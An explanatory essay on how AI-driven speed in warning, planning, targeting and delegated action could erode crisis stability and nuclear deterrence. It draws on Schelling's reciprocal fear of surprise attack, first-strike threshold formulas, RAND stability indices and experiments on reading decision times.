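# How pressure to act fast can weaken deterrence when AI shortens decision time in a crisis

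## Deterrence, crisis stability and the time to decide

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the rival expect to lose more than it would gain. Armed states rely on it most in a crisis, the period between peace and war. During a crisis, according to the University of Maryland paper *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, opponents threaten each other, move their forces and raise or lower alert levels while diplomacy continues. A government that waits learns more about its rival's intentions, but it may lose forces, territory or reputation in the meantime. Militaries are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the systems that warn of attacks, draw up plans and guide weapons, in large part for its speed. Whether that speed strengthens or weakens deterrence depends on how each side reacts to the other's haste.

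### The basic terms

A state practises deterrence when it lets a neighbour know that invading would lead to the loss of the neighbour's own ports and refineries. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it as a strategy of making sure that any aggressor would suffer unacceptable consequences. Deterrence depends on what the rival expects, so a state that would in fact retaliate deters nobody if its rival believes that a surprise attack would destroy its arsenal or cut the weapons off from the people who give the orders.

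Strategists therefore put weight on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles give a state this ability because they can stay hidden at sea even when their home port is bombed. Mobile missile launchers on land serve the same purpose, since an attacker has to find them before hitting them.

Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressed to strike first, even when war seems possible. It may hold through a very tense week between rivals whose missiles are all on undetectable submarines, because neither could disarm the other by firing. Specialists distinguish it from arms race stability, which means that neither side has an incentive to build up its forces. New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* cites a US arms control negotiator's definition of strategic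 stability that includes both. Two states can have one without the other, and haste threatens crisis stability more directly than arms race stability.

Pre-emption is striking because one believes the rival is about to strike, as when an air force bombs an airfield where it thinks crews are arming aircraft for a raid. That belief may be wrong, for example if the crews are preparing for an exercise. A leader may also pre-empt without expecting to win. Powell explains in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* that even if no first strike can spare the attacker a terrible retaliation, striking first may look like the least bad course when it brings some advantage and war seems likely enough anyway. This first-mover advantage is the difference between a side's outcome if it strikes first and its outcome if the rival does.

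Resolve is a state's willingness to accept losses and risks rather than give way. For example, a government shows resolve when it endures a long blockade instead of handing over a disputed island. Rivals cannot observe resolve directly, so they infer it from what the state does, including how quickly it reacts.

Launch on warning is a policy that allows nuclear retaliation when sensors such as satellites and radars report an attack, before any warhead lands. Canadian Pugwash Group's *No Launch on Warning* points out that leaders under this policy must decide for or against launching while the missiles can still get away before the first detonation. The deadline therefore applies even to a leader who decides not to launch. American writers often use "launch under attack" for much the same thing. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* explains it as the option to fire US land-based missiles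 after Russia has launched its missiles but before they destroy their targets. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate with whatever survives, which US policy also permits, according to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*

### Four stages of a decision

A state responds to a rival's move in four stages: detection, assessment, choice, and transmission and execution. Official accounts use similar lists, such as the US Congressional Research Service's "identifying, assessing, communicating, deciding, and launching". Officers often use a more general scheme, the American strategist John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

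Detection happens when a sensor registers something. In a nuclear attack on the United States, a satellite would pick up the heat of a rocket motor, and a radar would later track the missile. In a border dispute, the only evidence may be a drone picture of trucks on a road at night.

Assessment has to establish whether a signal is real and what it means. To check whether it is real, the United States compares sensors that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, so that a fault in one kind of instrument is not mistaken for an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives the official name for this practice, "dual phenomenology". Interpreting the signal is harder. Dennis Phua points out in RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) that the same troop movement can be coercion, a signal, a precaution, a gesture to the public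 at home or the start of a war. Software can flag the movement in seconds, but working out the intention behind it still takes context and argument, and often a call to an ally.

Someone with authority then makes a choice. In the American nuclear case, that person is the President alone, who would confer with military and civilian advisers and then pick from a book of prepared plans or, if time allowed, ask for a new one. Planners write these plans in peacetime to save time in a crisis, but a plan written years earlier may fit the situation badly.

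Transmission and execution cover everything from the order to its effect. Forces have to receive the order, confirm that it is genuine and carry it out. Cortino and Murphy describe the standard for US nuclear forces as "always/never", under which the system must always deliver a real presidential order and never release a weapon without one. The checks that prevent unauthorized use take up some of the time available to deliver and carry out a real order.

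In practice the stages overlap. Leaders begin to choose while assessment continues, and new detections disrupt choices already made. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, observes that the time available for the whole sequence may shrink to minutes when a state intends to launch on warning, while in other situations leaders may have days or weeks.

### What a state has and what its rival sees

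Two measures of time are easy to confuse. Decision time is the time left for judgement between a usable warning and the last moment at which a response is still possible. For an attack already on its way, it comes out of a subtraction:

decision time = time until the attack takes effect − time to detect and assess it − time to transmit and execute the response

In *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, Lewis starts with the missiles' flight time and subtracts the time needed for launch procedures, then the time warning crews use before the President hears anything.

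The formula assumes that a state must begin its response before the attack lands. This is true for missiles in silos that the attack would destroy, but much less true for submarines that would survive it. A state willing to retaliate from submarines can delay its decision until well after the first explosion. Decision time therefore depends on the forces a state has built and which of them it insists on using, as well as on the rival's missiles.

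Response time is the time a state takes to answer a rival's move, as the rival sees it. A cabinet may put its staff on alert, recall its ambassador for advice and debate all night, but a rival who sees none of this will think the state has not yet responded. Phua separates internal alerts and reversible steps from visible troop movements, public statements and commitments to allies, and only what is visible counts in measuring response time. A state may therefore look slow because it used all of its ample decision time, or quick because it had almost none and barely deliberated.

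The speed of a weapon is also different from the speed of a decision. A weapon is fast if little time passes between the order and its effect, while a decision is fast if little time passes between the first signal and the order. A hypersonic missile is a fast weapon, but the decision to launch it is slow if a cabinet needs a day to agree, whereas a commander with standing orders to fire can decide quickly even if the weapon is an old gun. Faster weapons leave the rival less time to decide, but faster detection and assessment of threats may not. A government that uses the time saved to think has longer to decide, and the rival loses no time. If it uses the time saved to act sooner, the rival has less time to prevent the attack or prepare for it.

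### The speed loop

In the speed loop, each side moves faster because it fears being too slow. This leaves the other side less time to decide, which renews the fear. The loop has four links.

1. Moving first pays. Each side expects to do better if it acts before the other does.
2. Delay is costly, and the rival may read it as weakness. Waiting can lose forces or ground, and it can also lose a reputation for resolve.
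3. Each side therefore shortens its response. It raises alert levels, buys faster systems, drops steps from its procedures or hands authority downwards.
4. The other side now has less time and more to fear. Acting first looks more attractive to it than before, and waiting looks more dangerous.

This can happen even if neither side wants war. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe part of the cycle in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on new technologies and strategic stability. They suggest that states that see new threats to their nuclear forces might adopt launch on warning, plan more for pre-emption, or give subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions (pre-delegation). Each of these protects a state's ability to retaliate but could make the next crisis less stable.

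A hypothetical case shows one turn of the loop. Torvia and Lesk both claim a strip of farmland along a river. One night somebody fires on a Torvian patrol, and each government blames the other. Torvia moves rocket launchers to the heights on its bank, where they can protect the patrols but can also hit the bridges that Lesk's army would have to cross to defend the farmland. Lesk's officers know that a surprise salvo could destroy those bridges, and that their own guns could wreck the launchers while the crews are still unloading them. Commanders on both sides know that whoever fires first will be better off.

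Lesk's ministers still wait. They spend the night questioning their own border guards to find out who shot at the patrol. From across the river, Torvia sees quiet roads and hears no statement. Some of its generals conclude that Lesk is unwilling to fight, and they move the launchers further forward. By morning, Lesk's ministers think their caution was a mistake, because their position is worse and they look timid.

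So the cabinet speeds up its response. It authorises the border commander to fire on the launchers if a salvo seems to be starting, without asking the capital first. Her staff load strike plans into a program that updates the targets whenever a drone finds a launcher in a new place. The ministers intend these changes to deter an attack, and they allow news of them to spread.

Torvia's president had counted on having time to phone his counterpart before any shooting began. Now his analysts tell him that Lesk's guns turn towards each launcher almost as soon as it stops moving, and that the officer in charge needs nobody's permission to fire. A misfire on the heights could bring down a barrage before anyone can make a call. Although nobody has fired since the patrol came under attack, he has more reason than he had the day before to think that war is close and that the first salvo will decide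 it. His generals are already drafting standing orders of their own.

### Where AI can enter

AI can act on this cycle in four ways: through faster warning, faster planning, faster attack and delegated action.

A government that learns of a movement sooner comes under pressure to answer it sooner. Phua worries that a government needs less confidence to respond visibly than to interpret the movement soundly, so it may respond first. Faster warning can also relieve the pressure. Trinkunas and Lin expect that surveillance from space, and AI that picks out the meaningful signals in large amounts of data, could give leaders more time and a better picture. Phua also grants that faster warning can strengthen deterrence.

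In planning, each side can use AI to shorten its response. The typical tool is a decision-support system, software that sorts information, assesses threats or proposes actions to a human who decides. An essay from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, describes AI that combines data at high speed and weighs possible courses of action, and predicts that the advantage will pass to whichever side can act coherently at that pace. The human still decides, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can reduce the decision to a formality.

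AI that speeds up an attack increases the benefit of moving first. Software can speed up an attack by finding the target sooner, even if the weapon flies no faster. Shanahan singles out AI that could reliably locate mobile launchers and submerged submarines, because a state that doubts its second-strike capability would survive has a stronger motive to strike first.

When action is delegated to an AI system, humans either make no decision or make it earlier, when they set the conditions under which the system may act. This shortens the response more than anything else can and leaves the other side with the least time. In United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, Tshilidzi Marwala imagines one side's system predicting aggression and taking a defensive stance. The other side's system classifies that stance as preparation for an attack, and the two escalate on predictions alone. Dumbacher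 notes that US policy rules out handing the nuclear launch decision to a machine, and that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that it should stay with humans. Delegated action is therefore likelier in air defence, drones and cyber operations, where a crisis can begin well below the nuclear level.

Each link in the loop is a claim about how states behave. Any of these claims may be false in a given crisis, and the loop stops if one is, so each needs to be tested separately. Moving first may gain nothing because the rival's forces would survive. The rival may interpret a pause as a sign of confidence. A government that fears being too slow may hide or disperse its forces instead of speeding up its decisions. The other side may not notice that it has less time, or may have had so much that losing some changes nothing.

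## Why moving first can pay

Most governments in a crisis would prefer no war to a war that they started and won. They may still attack, because each fears that the other is about to. The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. He asked whether two rational players could push each other into a war that neither wanted, just by working out what the other expected. His answer was mostly no, but he found some important exceptions.

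### Reciprocal fear

The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) opens the chapter with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

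A temptation to strike first that is too small to start a war by itself may grow as each state takes the other's fear into account. Torvia's president does not want to shell Lesk, but he knows that Lesk's commander may fire if she thinks a salvo is coming, and she knows that he knows this. Whether this is enough to start a war depends on how sure each must be that the other will attack before striking first becomes the better choice.

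### How sure a government has to be

Suppose a government and its rival must each choose, at the same moment, whether to strike or wait. If both wait, neither loses anything. Let F be the government's loss if it alone strikes, B its loss if both strike, and S its loss if only the rival strikes. The government believes the rival will strike with probability p.

If the government strikes, it pays F when the rival was waiting and B when the rival was attacking too. Its expected cost is (1 − p)F + pB. If it waits, it pays only when the rival attacks, so its expected cost is pS. Striking is the cheaper choice when

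(1 − p)F + pB < pS

and, after collecting the terms in p, when

p > F / (F + S − B)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. It applies only if F is above zero, because a government that expected to gain from a surprise attack would have reason to launch one even if it feared nothing. S also has to be larger than B. If going second is no worse than fighting at the same time, the threshold is 1 or higher, and even a government that is certain of an attack has no reason to hurry.

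Schelling states the same rule as odds in a footnote. In the notation used here, a government should strike when p / (1 − p) is greater than F / (S − B). Here F is the loss from attacking by mistake, and S − B is the loss from mistakenly holding back.

The advantage of moving first depends heavily on the forces that the two sides have built. Two examples illustrate this, using invented losses on a scale where 100 is the worst outcome.

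| | Secure retaliation | Large first-mover advantage |
|---|---|---|
| F, striking a waiting rival | 95 | 40 |
| B, both striking | 98 | 70 |
| S, waiting while the rival strikes | 100 | 100 |
| First-mover advantage (S − F) | 5 | 60 |
| Threshold | 95/97, about 0.98 | 40/70, about 0.57 |

In the secure-retaliation case, each side keeps most of its missiles on submarines that the other cannot find. A first strike destroys some bases and airfields, but the retaliation is nearly as terrible as what the attacker would have suffered by waiting. A government would gain from striking first only if it were more than about 98% sure that the other side was going to attack.

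In the other case, both sides keep their missiles at a few known sites, so whoever fires first destroys most of the other's arsenal. A side that strikes first still loses 40, while in peace it loses nothing, so neither side has reason to attack a rival it trusts to wait. But a side needs to be only 57% sure (odds of 4 to 3) that its rival will attack before striking first becomes the better choice. A leader who thinks an attack is less likely than that should wait even in this case, which fits the rarity of pre-emptive wars.

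### How one side's fear adds to the other's

The probability p is a guess about what the rival will do, and the rival has a threshold of its own. When changes in weapons lower both thresholds, each government needs less evidence of an attack before it strikes. Each also has more reason to expect an attack, because its rival needs less evidence too.

A crude example shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose each government knows the costs on both sides but not how frightened the other is, so it treats every level of fear between 0 and 100% as equally likely. With secure retaliation, the rival strikes only if its fear is above 98%, and the government puts the chance of that at about 2%. With the large first-mover advantage, the rival strikes if its fear is above 57%, and the chance of that is about 43%. The gap between the government's estimate of the chance of attack and the level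 at which it would strike first shrinks from 96 percentage points to 14. One ambiguous radar picture might close that gap. If both thresholds were below 50%, each side would strike even without a radar warning, because it would fear that the other was frightened enough to attack.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, described this double effect in a real policy choice. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he defined "critical risk" as the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. He assumed that striking would give the Soviet Union the same outcome whether or not the United States was also attacking, so B equals F and the threshold simplifies to F / S.

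Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American intermediate-range missiles in Europe at fixed sites with little protection. These missiles could weaken deterrence even though they would add to the American arsenal. Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them without warning, so they would hardly change the outcome of a well-planned Soviet first strike. But they would make being hit first much worse for the Soviet Union, which would raise S and lower the Soviet threshold. They would also make striking first much better for the United States, which would lower F and, with it, the American threshold. Soviet leaders who noticed the American temptation to strike first would also think an attack more likely. Ellsberg suggested that mutual fear matters most when both sides' critical risks are low.

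Schelling found that two players who fear a surprise attack may still both choose to wait. In his game, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. Attacking is the better choice only if the other player is more than 50% likely to attack. Each player also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or a mistake, and both know these chances exactly. When the chance is 0.2 for each, choosing to wait is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both choose to wait. Thinking about the other's fear makes no difference, because each can see that the other has no good reason to attack. When the chance is 0.8 for one player and 0.2 for the other, the more reliable player attacks in self-defence, and the less reliable one expects this and attacks too.

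Therefore, when rational players know everything about each other, either the danger stays at the level of the original mistakes or an attack becomes certain. The fear does not build up gradually, and Schelling says he gets no regular "multiplier" from this game.

Fear can escalate between two sides once a model drops the assumption that they are calm and perfectly informed. Two nervous people with guns frighten each other in steps, because each becomes more likely to shoot when he sees that the other is nervous. A committee can behave the same way if its members differ in how much danger they will tolerate before attacking and the vote depends on who attends. An imperfect warning system is the closest case to modern militaries. It can miss a real attack or report a false one, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A frightened government accepts weaker evidence before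 it fires, which makes it more likely to fire on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and accepts weaker evidence as well.

This kind of feedback may level off or keep growing. Suppose each side has a 5% chance of attacking by mistake and adds half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. Both chances settle at 10%. If each side adds nine tenths of a point instead, they settle at 50%, and if it adds a full point, they never settle. But Schelling also noticed that a rival's better warning is a reason to be careful, because the rival is harder to surprise and an attack launched by mistake would bring heavier losses. He warned, however, that some improvements in warning technology could leave both sides with more false alarms.

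Fear may not lead to aggression at all. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), a paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, gives a more general condition for when it does. A side that expects aggression becomes more aggressive itself if its losses from conflict would be small and the first-mover advantage is large. Otherwise it becomes less aggressive, because it most wants to avoid a fight with an aggressive rival. A conventional raid in which the first salvo decides the outcome fits the condition for mutual escalation better than a nuclear war between large, well-hidden arsenals.

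### An index for whole arsenals

In their 1989 RAND report *First-Strike Stability*, Glenn Kent and David Thaler presented a method for measuring the temptation to strike first, given the actual American and Soviet forces. They defined first-strike stability by how each superpower perceives the other's motives, which makes the fear of being attacked central.

The method compares what a side would suffer if it struck first with what it would suffer if it waited and the rival struck. An analyst works through a nuclear exchange twice, with a different side firing first each time, and estimates the costs. In the notation used above, the index multiplies the two ratios:

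index = (F₁ / S₁) × (F₂ / S₂)

An index close to 1 means neither side gains much by going first, while an index close to 0 means at least one side gains a great deal. Each ratio equals Ellsberg's critical risk. In the illustration with secure retaliation, the index is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. With the large first-mover advantage, it is 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.16.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), an earlier version of the RAND work, found no undue instability in the forces of the time. It also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might even harm it, because the types of weapon and how each side bases them matter more than the totals. Three decades earlier, Schelling had similarly argued that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving.

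Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that stability was robust at the time, but that a nationwide defence competing with the other superpower's missiles would generally erode it. This is probably because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. It would then lower F by more than it lowered S.

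The index leaves out B, which can change the decision a lot. If B in the second illustration were 95 instead of 70, the threshold would rise from 0.57 to 0.89, but the index would stay at 0.16. Multiplying the ratios also hides which side is tempted to go first. Two sides with ratios of 0.40 each have the same index as a pair with ratios of 1 and 0.16, although only one government in the second pair would gain by going first.

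A deeper problem is that the index shows what leaders would find if they did the calculation. In a crisis they may do it badly or not at all, so a government might strike when the index is high or hold back when it is low. In another RAND report, *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) approached the subject through models of how people decide.

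### Greed and fear

A government may attack because it wants what the attack would win, or because it fears what would happen if it waited. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) separate these two motives in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*. They began by asking why weapons, if they deter by making war more destructive, would prevent war in some places and contribute to it in others. Most scholars agree that nuclear weapons helped keep the superpowers from fighting each other, and also that the spread of semi-automatic weapons has fed civil wars in Africa.

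In the model, two groups choose in every period between peace and attack. As long as both choose peace, each receives a benefit π per period. Each discounts the future by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so lasting peace is worth π / (1 − δ) to each group. As soon as either group attacks, the game ends with fixed payoffs. These are highest for a group that attacks by surprise, lower for each group if both attack at once, and lowest for the victim of a surprise attack.

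The predatory motive is the payoff from surprising a peaceful neighbour minus the value of lasting peace. The pre-emptive motive is the payoff from fighting at the same time as an attacker minus the payoff from being surprised.

If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters. Peace can last whenever neither would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour, however terrible a surprise would be, because neither expects one. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then let each group see the value of peace through a slightly blurred private signal. A group that thinks peace is worth keeping now has to consider that the other may have received a gloomier signal, or may suspect that it has. For two equally armed groups, peace survives only if

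predatory motive + pre-emptive motive < 0

This means that F must be larger than S − B, which is the same as a threshold above one half. The condition holds even when the signals are almost perfectly accurate, because a very small doubt about how the other side sees things is enough to make the loss from being surprised matter.

Both earlier illustrations pass this test. With secure retaliation, F is 95 and S − B is only 2. With the large first-mover advantage, F is 40 and S − B is 30, so peace holds only narrowly. If a new weapon lowered F to 25 for both sides, the threshold would fall to 0.45 and peace would fail, even though neither side would profit from attacking a rival it knew to be peaceful.

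The separation of motives solves the puzzle about weapons. More destructive weapons make a surprise attack less profitable, which weakens the predatory motive. They also make it worse to be the victim of one, which can strengthen the pre-emptive motive. Very destructive weapons will usually deter, while weapons in the middle of the range may make war more likely. When the groups are unequally armed, the model multiplies their positions together, and peace requires

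F₁ × F₂ > (S₁ − B₁) × (S₂ − B₂)

Unequal strength can therefore help. A strong group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a weak one gains little by launching one, so the right-hand side may be small. The weak group still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable. The published version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2010), keeps the main results on weapons and inequality.

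In their model, Chassang and Padro i Miquel deliberately leave out bargaining, decisions about how many weapons to buy, and leaders' private reasons for war. For a study of haste, the more serious gap is that both groups move simultaneously in every period, and neither receives a warning or runs out of time to think. Such a model can represent faster weapons only as a change in the payoffs.

### Finding launchers and submarines

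AI might change these payoffs by making hidden forces easier to find. If software could locate a rival's mobile missiles, F would fall, because the rival would have fewer surviving missiles to retaliate with. The rival would lose more by waiting, so its S would rise. Both thresholds would fall, as in Ellsberg's example of the missiles in Europe.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reviews the arguments on both sides. On land, drones could watch mobile launchers constantly. Algorithms could combine the drones' pictures with other intelligence quickly enough to track the launchers almost in real time, and fast, accurate conventional weapons could then destroy them.

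A navy could place sensors in advance at narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and learn when a missile submarine passes through. AI could also help decide where to search. The US Office of Naval Research has run a project, Task Force Ocean, that aimed to collect more ocean data and train software to track better than people can.

Horowitz doubts that this is enough for a disarming strike. An attacker that can locate a launcher at a given moment still has to track all the launchers at once across what may be a very large country, send their positions to the forces that will strike, and get weapons to the targets, which will have moved by then. In a crisis, the rival would also be doing its best to hide its launchers.

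Even a very accurate first strike can leave the attacker open to retaliation. Suppose a rival has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about an 8% chance of destroying them all, and on average two or three survive. At 99% for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all is still only about 61%. Since a single surviving launcher could destroy a city, the risk from retaliation would stay high until tracking was nearly perfect. However, the chances may not be independent. Software that had learned to recognise one kind of camouflage might find every launcher that used it, then miss them all after the rival changed the pattern.

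Submarines are even harder to track. Underwater drones have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but they are small, carry little power and cannot easily send messages through water. Tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take a very large number of sensors, along with better batteries, smaller electronics and better AI. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if all these technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

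He also thinks that an attacker who considers everything that could go wrong is likely to hesitate. That is a good reason to expect caution from the side with the tracking software. But the side that owns the launchers cannot inspect that software, so it has to allow for the possibility that the tracking works. Doubt about the technology may therefore keep F high for one side without doing much to reassure the other.

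The attacker may also be wrong about how well its own tools work. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and to judge it about right only after long experience. In the early period, a military might believe that AI had given it an advantage in surveillance and take more risks in a crisis. The thresholds depend on the losses that leaders expect, so a tracking system that does not work can still lower the thresholds if both governments believe it works.

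AI could also make retaliation more secure. A country with few nuclear weapons might put some of them on uncrewed aircraft or submarines that can stay out for months, and so rely less on bases that an enemy could bomb. Horowitz argues that this would raise the risk of accidents, with nobody on board to use judgement. He expects most countries to avoid such systems if they would loosen control over nuclear weapons. He names Russia as a large exception because of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that President Vladimir Putin described in 2018, although its existence is disputed.

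### Losing a conventional war too fast

A conventional war may also tempt a government to strike early. A government facing a faster, AI-equipped military might fear that it would lose before it had time to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear forces, or that an early attack would kill its leaders. Horowitz reports the argument that this fear could push states towards launch on warning or pre-delegation. The government would expect a higher S even if its missiles were perfectly safe, because the people who give the orders might be killed.

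Horowitz replies that nuclear states have always planned for conventional defeat. Their plans for using nuclear weapons mostly begin with things going badly on the battlefield and little time to react, so a faster defeat would not by itself undermine deterrence. This argument is persuasive where the nuclear forces and their communications are separate from the rest of the military. Horowitz concedes that it is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems. An attack on a headquarters or communications link meant only to win the conventional battle might then damage the nuclear forces too.

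### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz thinks no one can yet settle these questions with evidence, because militaries have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems. But he predicts that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less willing it will be to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A state that expects its submarines to survive gains little from a faster but less reliable system, while one that fears losing its whole arsenal may accept the unreliability for the sake of speed or endurance.

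Horowitz sees some signs of this already. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of the nuclear system, and the United States has long trusted its ability to retaliate. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which may see themselves as highly vulnerable, could find automation more tempting. Russia fits the pattern less well, because Horowitz explains its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons by its sense of conventional inferiority to the United States, rather than by doubt about whether its missiles would survive. That sense of inferiority may make Russia rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

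The prediction agrees with the threshold formula, since a state with secure forces has a high threshold and can wait. But Horowitz measures a state's confidence independently of AI, and better tracking would change that confidence. If a government came to believe that its rival could find its submarines, it would lose the confidence that had kept it cautious and might accept risky forms of automation it had previously refused.

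## When delay is read as weakness

A government can lose by waiting even when no attack is coming. If a rival concludes from the delay that the government would rather back down than fight, the rival may demand more next time. This second link in the speed loop depends on what the rival infers from response time.

### Why thinking can look like weakness

Suppose Torvia tells Lesk to pull back its border guards. If Lesk refuses within minutes, Torvia's president will probably conclude that Lesk never considered complying. But if Lesk's ministers deliberate overnight before refusing, he may guess that some of them wanted to comply. Ministers who weigh the consequences of refusing might give in if those consequences were worse, so he has a reason to make them worse.

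Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025), in *Shooting From the Hip*, build a psychological account of deterrence on this idea. They draw on a 2017 paper by McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi about retaliatory aggression, which humans share with many other animals. Retaliation exposes the victim to more harm and cannot undo the first attack, so a victim who weighs the consequences may let the matter drop. An attacker who expects such restraint may take the chance, but an attacker who expects an angry, automatic response has no reason to hope for it. On this account, evolution favoured people who retaliated without thinking, because their reputation protected them even when a particular fight did them more harm than good.

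Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that being obviously rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. For example, in a game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver known for good sense cannot convincingly threaten to keep going.

All this explains why an observer might read deliberation as weakness, but it is a poor guide to what a state should do. Rathbun and colleagues call automatic retaliation "ecologically rational", meaning that it worked well in the environment where humans evolved. Nobody then could destroy a city over a false alarm. Moreover, a reputation for automatic retaliation protects a state only if its rival is confident that behaving well will keep it safe. A rival that fears being attacked by mistake has more reason to strike first, like Schelling's nervous man with a gun.

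### What response times reveal in bargaining

People choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when two options seem about equally good. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, asked whether opponents notice this and exploit it. In their example, a buyer turns down a price of $30. A buyer who thinks the good is worth $35 gives up only $5 and can refuse at once, while one who thinks it is worth $50 gives up $20, so refusing is harder and takes longer. A seller who hears "no" after a long pause can guess that the buyer values the good highly, and need not lower the price much.

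In the experiments, a seller offered a voucher to a buyer, and only the buyer knew its value, a random number from 0 to 100. If the buyer refused the first price, the seller named a second, but any earnings from a sale then shrank by a fifth. If the buyer refused again, both earned nothing. Players did this 20 times for real money, with changing partners.

In one experiment, 66 participants first bargained without seeing each other's timing. All of them then played as sellers against the recorded refusals, and the screen showed how many seconds each buyer had taken. In the other experiment, each of the 90 participants bargained in two blocks of rounds. In one block the seller saw a message as soon as the buyer had decided, and in the other the timing stayed hidden.

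Buyers refused more slowly when they had more to gain by accepting. Sellers who saw the response times on screen mostly understood this, since 57 of the 66 tended to ask slower buyers for a higher second price. After a refusal, sellers earned an average of 14.1 units when they could see the times and 11.6 when they could not.

Buyers decided faster when they knew the seller could see their timing, but this hid only part of the information. Their times still reflected how much they were giving up, and after a refusal sellers earned 13.7 units when they could see the timing and 10.7 when they could not. One reason may be that a buyer who decides too soon will sometimes accept a bad offer or refuse a good one, so a keen buyer cannot imitate an uninterested one without risking a mistake.

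In the 90-person experiment, however, players used timing only in the second half. In the first half they behaved as if they were unaware of it, even when the message appeared on their screens. People may need to learn or be told that timing matters. Konovalov and Krajbich also surveyed 179 people who bargain in ordinary life, and 44% said they pay attention to how long the other side takes to respond. Only the size of the offer was a more common cue, at 85%. A military whose software logs the minute of every movement across the border resembles the sellers who had the times on their screens, and is more likely to use them.

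The standard model of such choices shows why even an exact time can mislead. In the drift-diffusion model, which Konovalov and Krajbich use, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary on one side or the other, and then acts. Let μ be the strength with which the evidence favours one option, and b the amount of evidence the person demands. With the noise set to 1 and no initial leaning, the average decision time is

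average time = (b / μ) × tanh(bμ)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as bμ grows. Imagine a resolute government (μ = 1) with careful procedures (b = 3). On average it takes about 2.99 units of time. A wavering government (μ = 0.5) with looser procedures (b = 2) takes about 3.05. A rival with a stopwatch could not tell them apart, although the resolute government would end up on its favoured side more than 99% of the time and the wavering one only about 88%.

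Observers may partly account for the difficulty of a decision when they interpret a delay. *How Long Should That Take?* describes two experiments, with 200 participants in total, on how people use someone's decision time to judge both how hard a choice was and what the person preferred. A rival who knows that a question is hard has less reason to treat a long delay as a lack of will.

### Doubt, trust and fear

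People also tend to interpret slowness as doubt outside bargaining. *Decision time as information in judgment and choice* (Van de Calseyde, Keren and Zeelenberg, 2014) found that such inferences affect whom people choose to work or negotiate with, even when the choice leaves them worse off. *We can guess the choices of others*, a Scimex press release, describes a study of people dividing money in which observers could often guess a stranger's preferences from response time alone. The observers had little other information, whereas governments usually know a good deal about each other.

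Helping someone without first weighing the sacrifice is a closer parallel to automatic retaliation. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) proposes that people value such help because a friend who weighs the sacrifice first may refuse when it is large. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments. In one, players chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them; in the other, the researchers measured how long players considered the cost. Players were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating players more, and those players were in fact more trustworthy.

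That evidence has since weakened. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested one central finding from each of 26 online studies, and 14 held up. The finding from Jordan and colleagues did not, even though the retest had 1,826 participants and the original study had 735. The retest covered only one of Jordan and colleagues' results, so the others may still stand.

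It is also unclear whether the idea carries over from help to retaliation. According to *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, helpers gain trust by ignoring the cost to themselves, but punishers do not. A retaliating state is more like a punisher. Its leaders may not mind, since they care more about being feared by the rival than being trusted. But a rival that does not trust them at all will find it harder to believe that waiting is safe.

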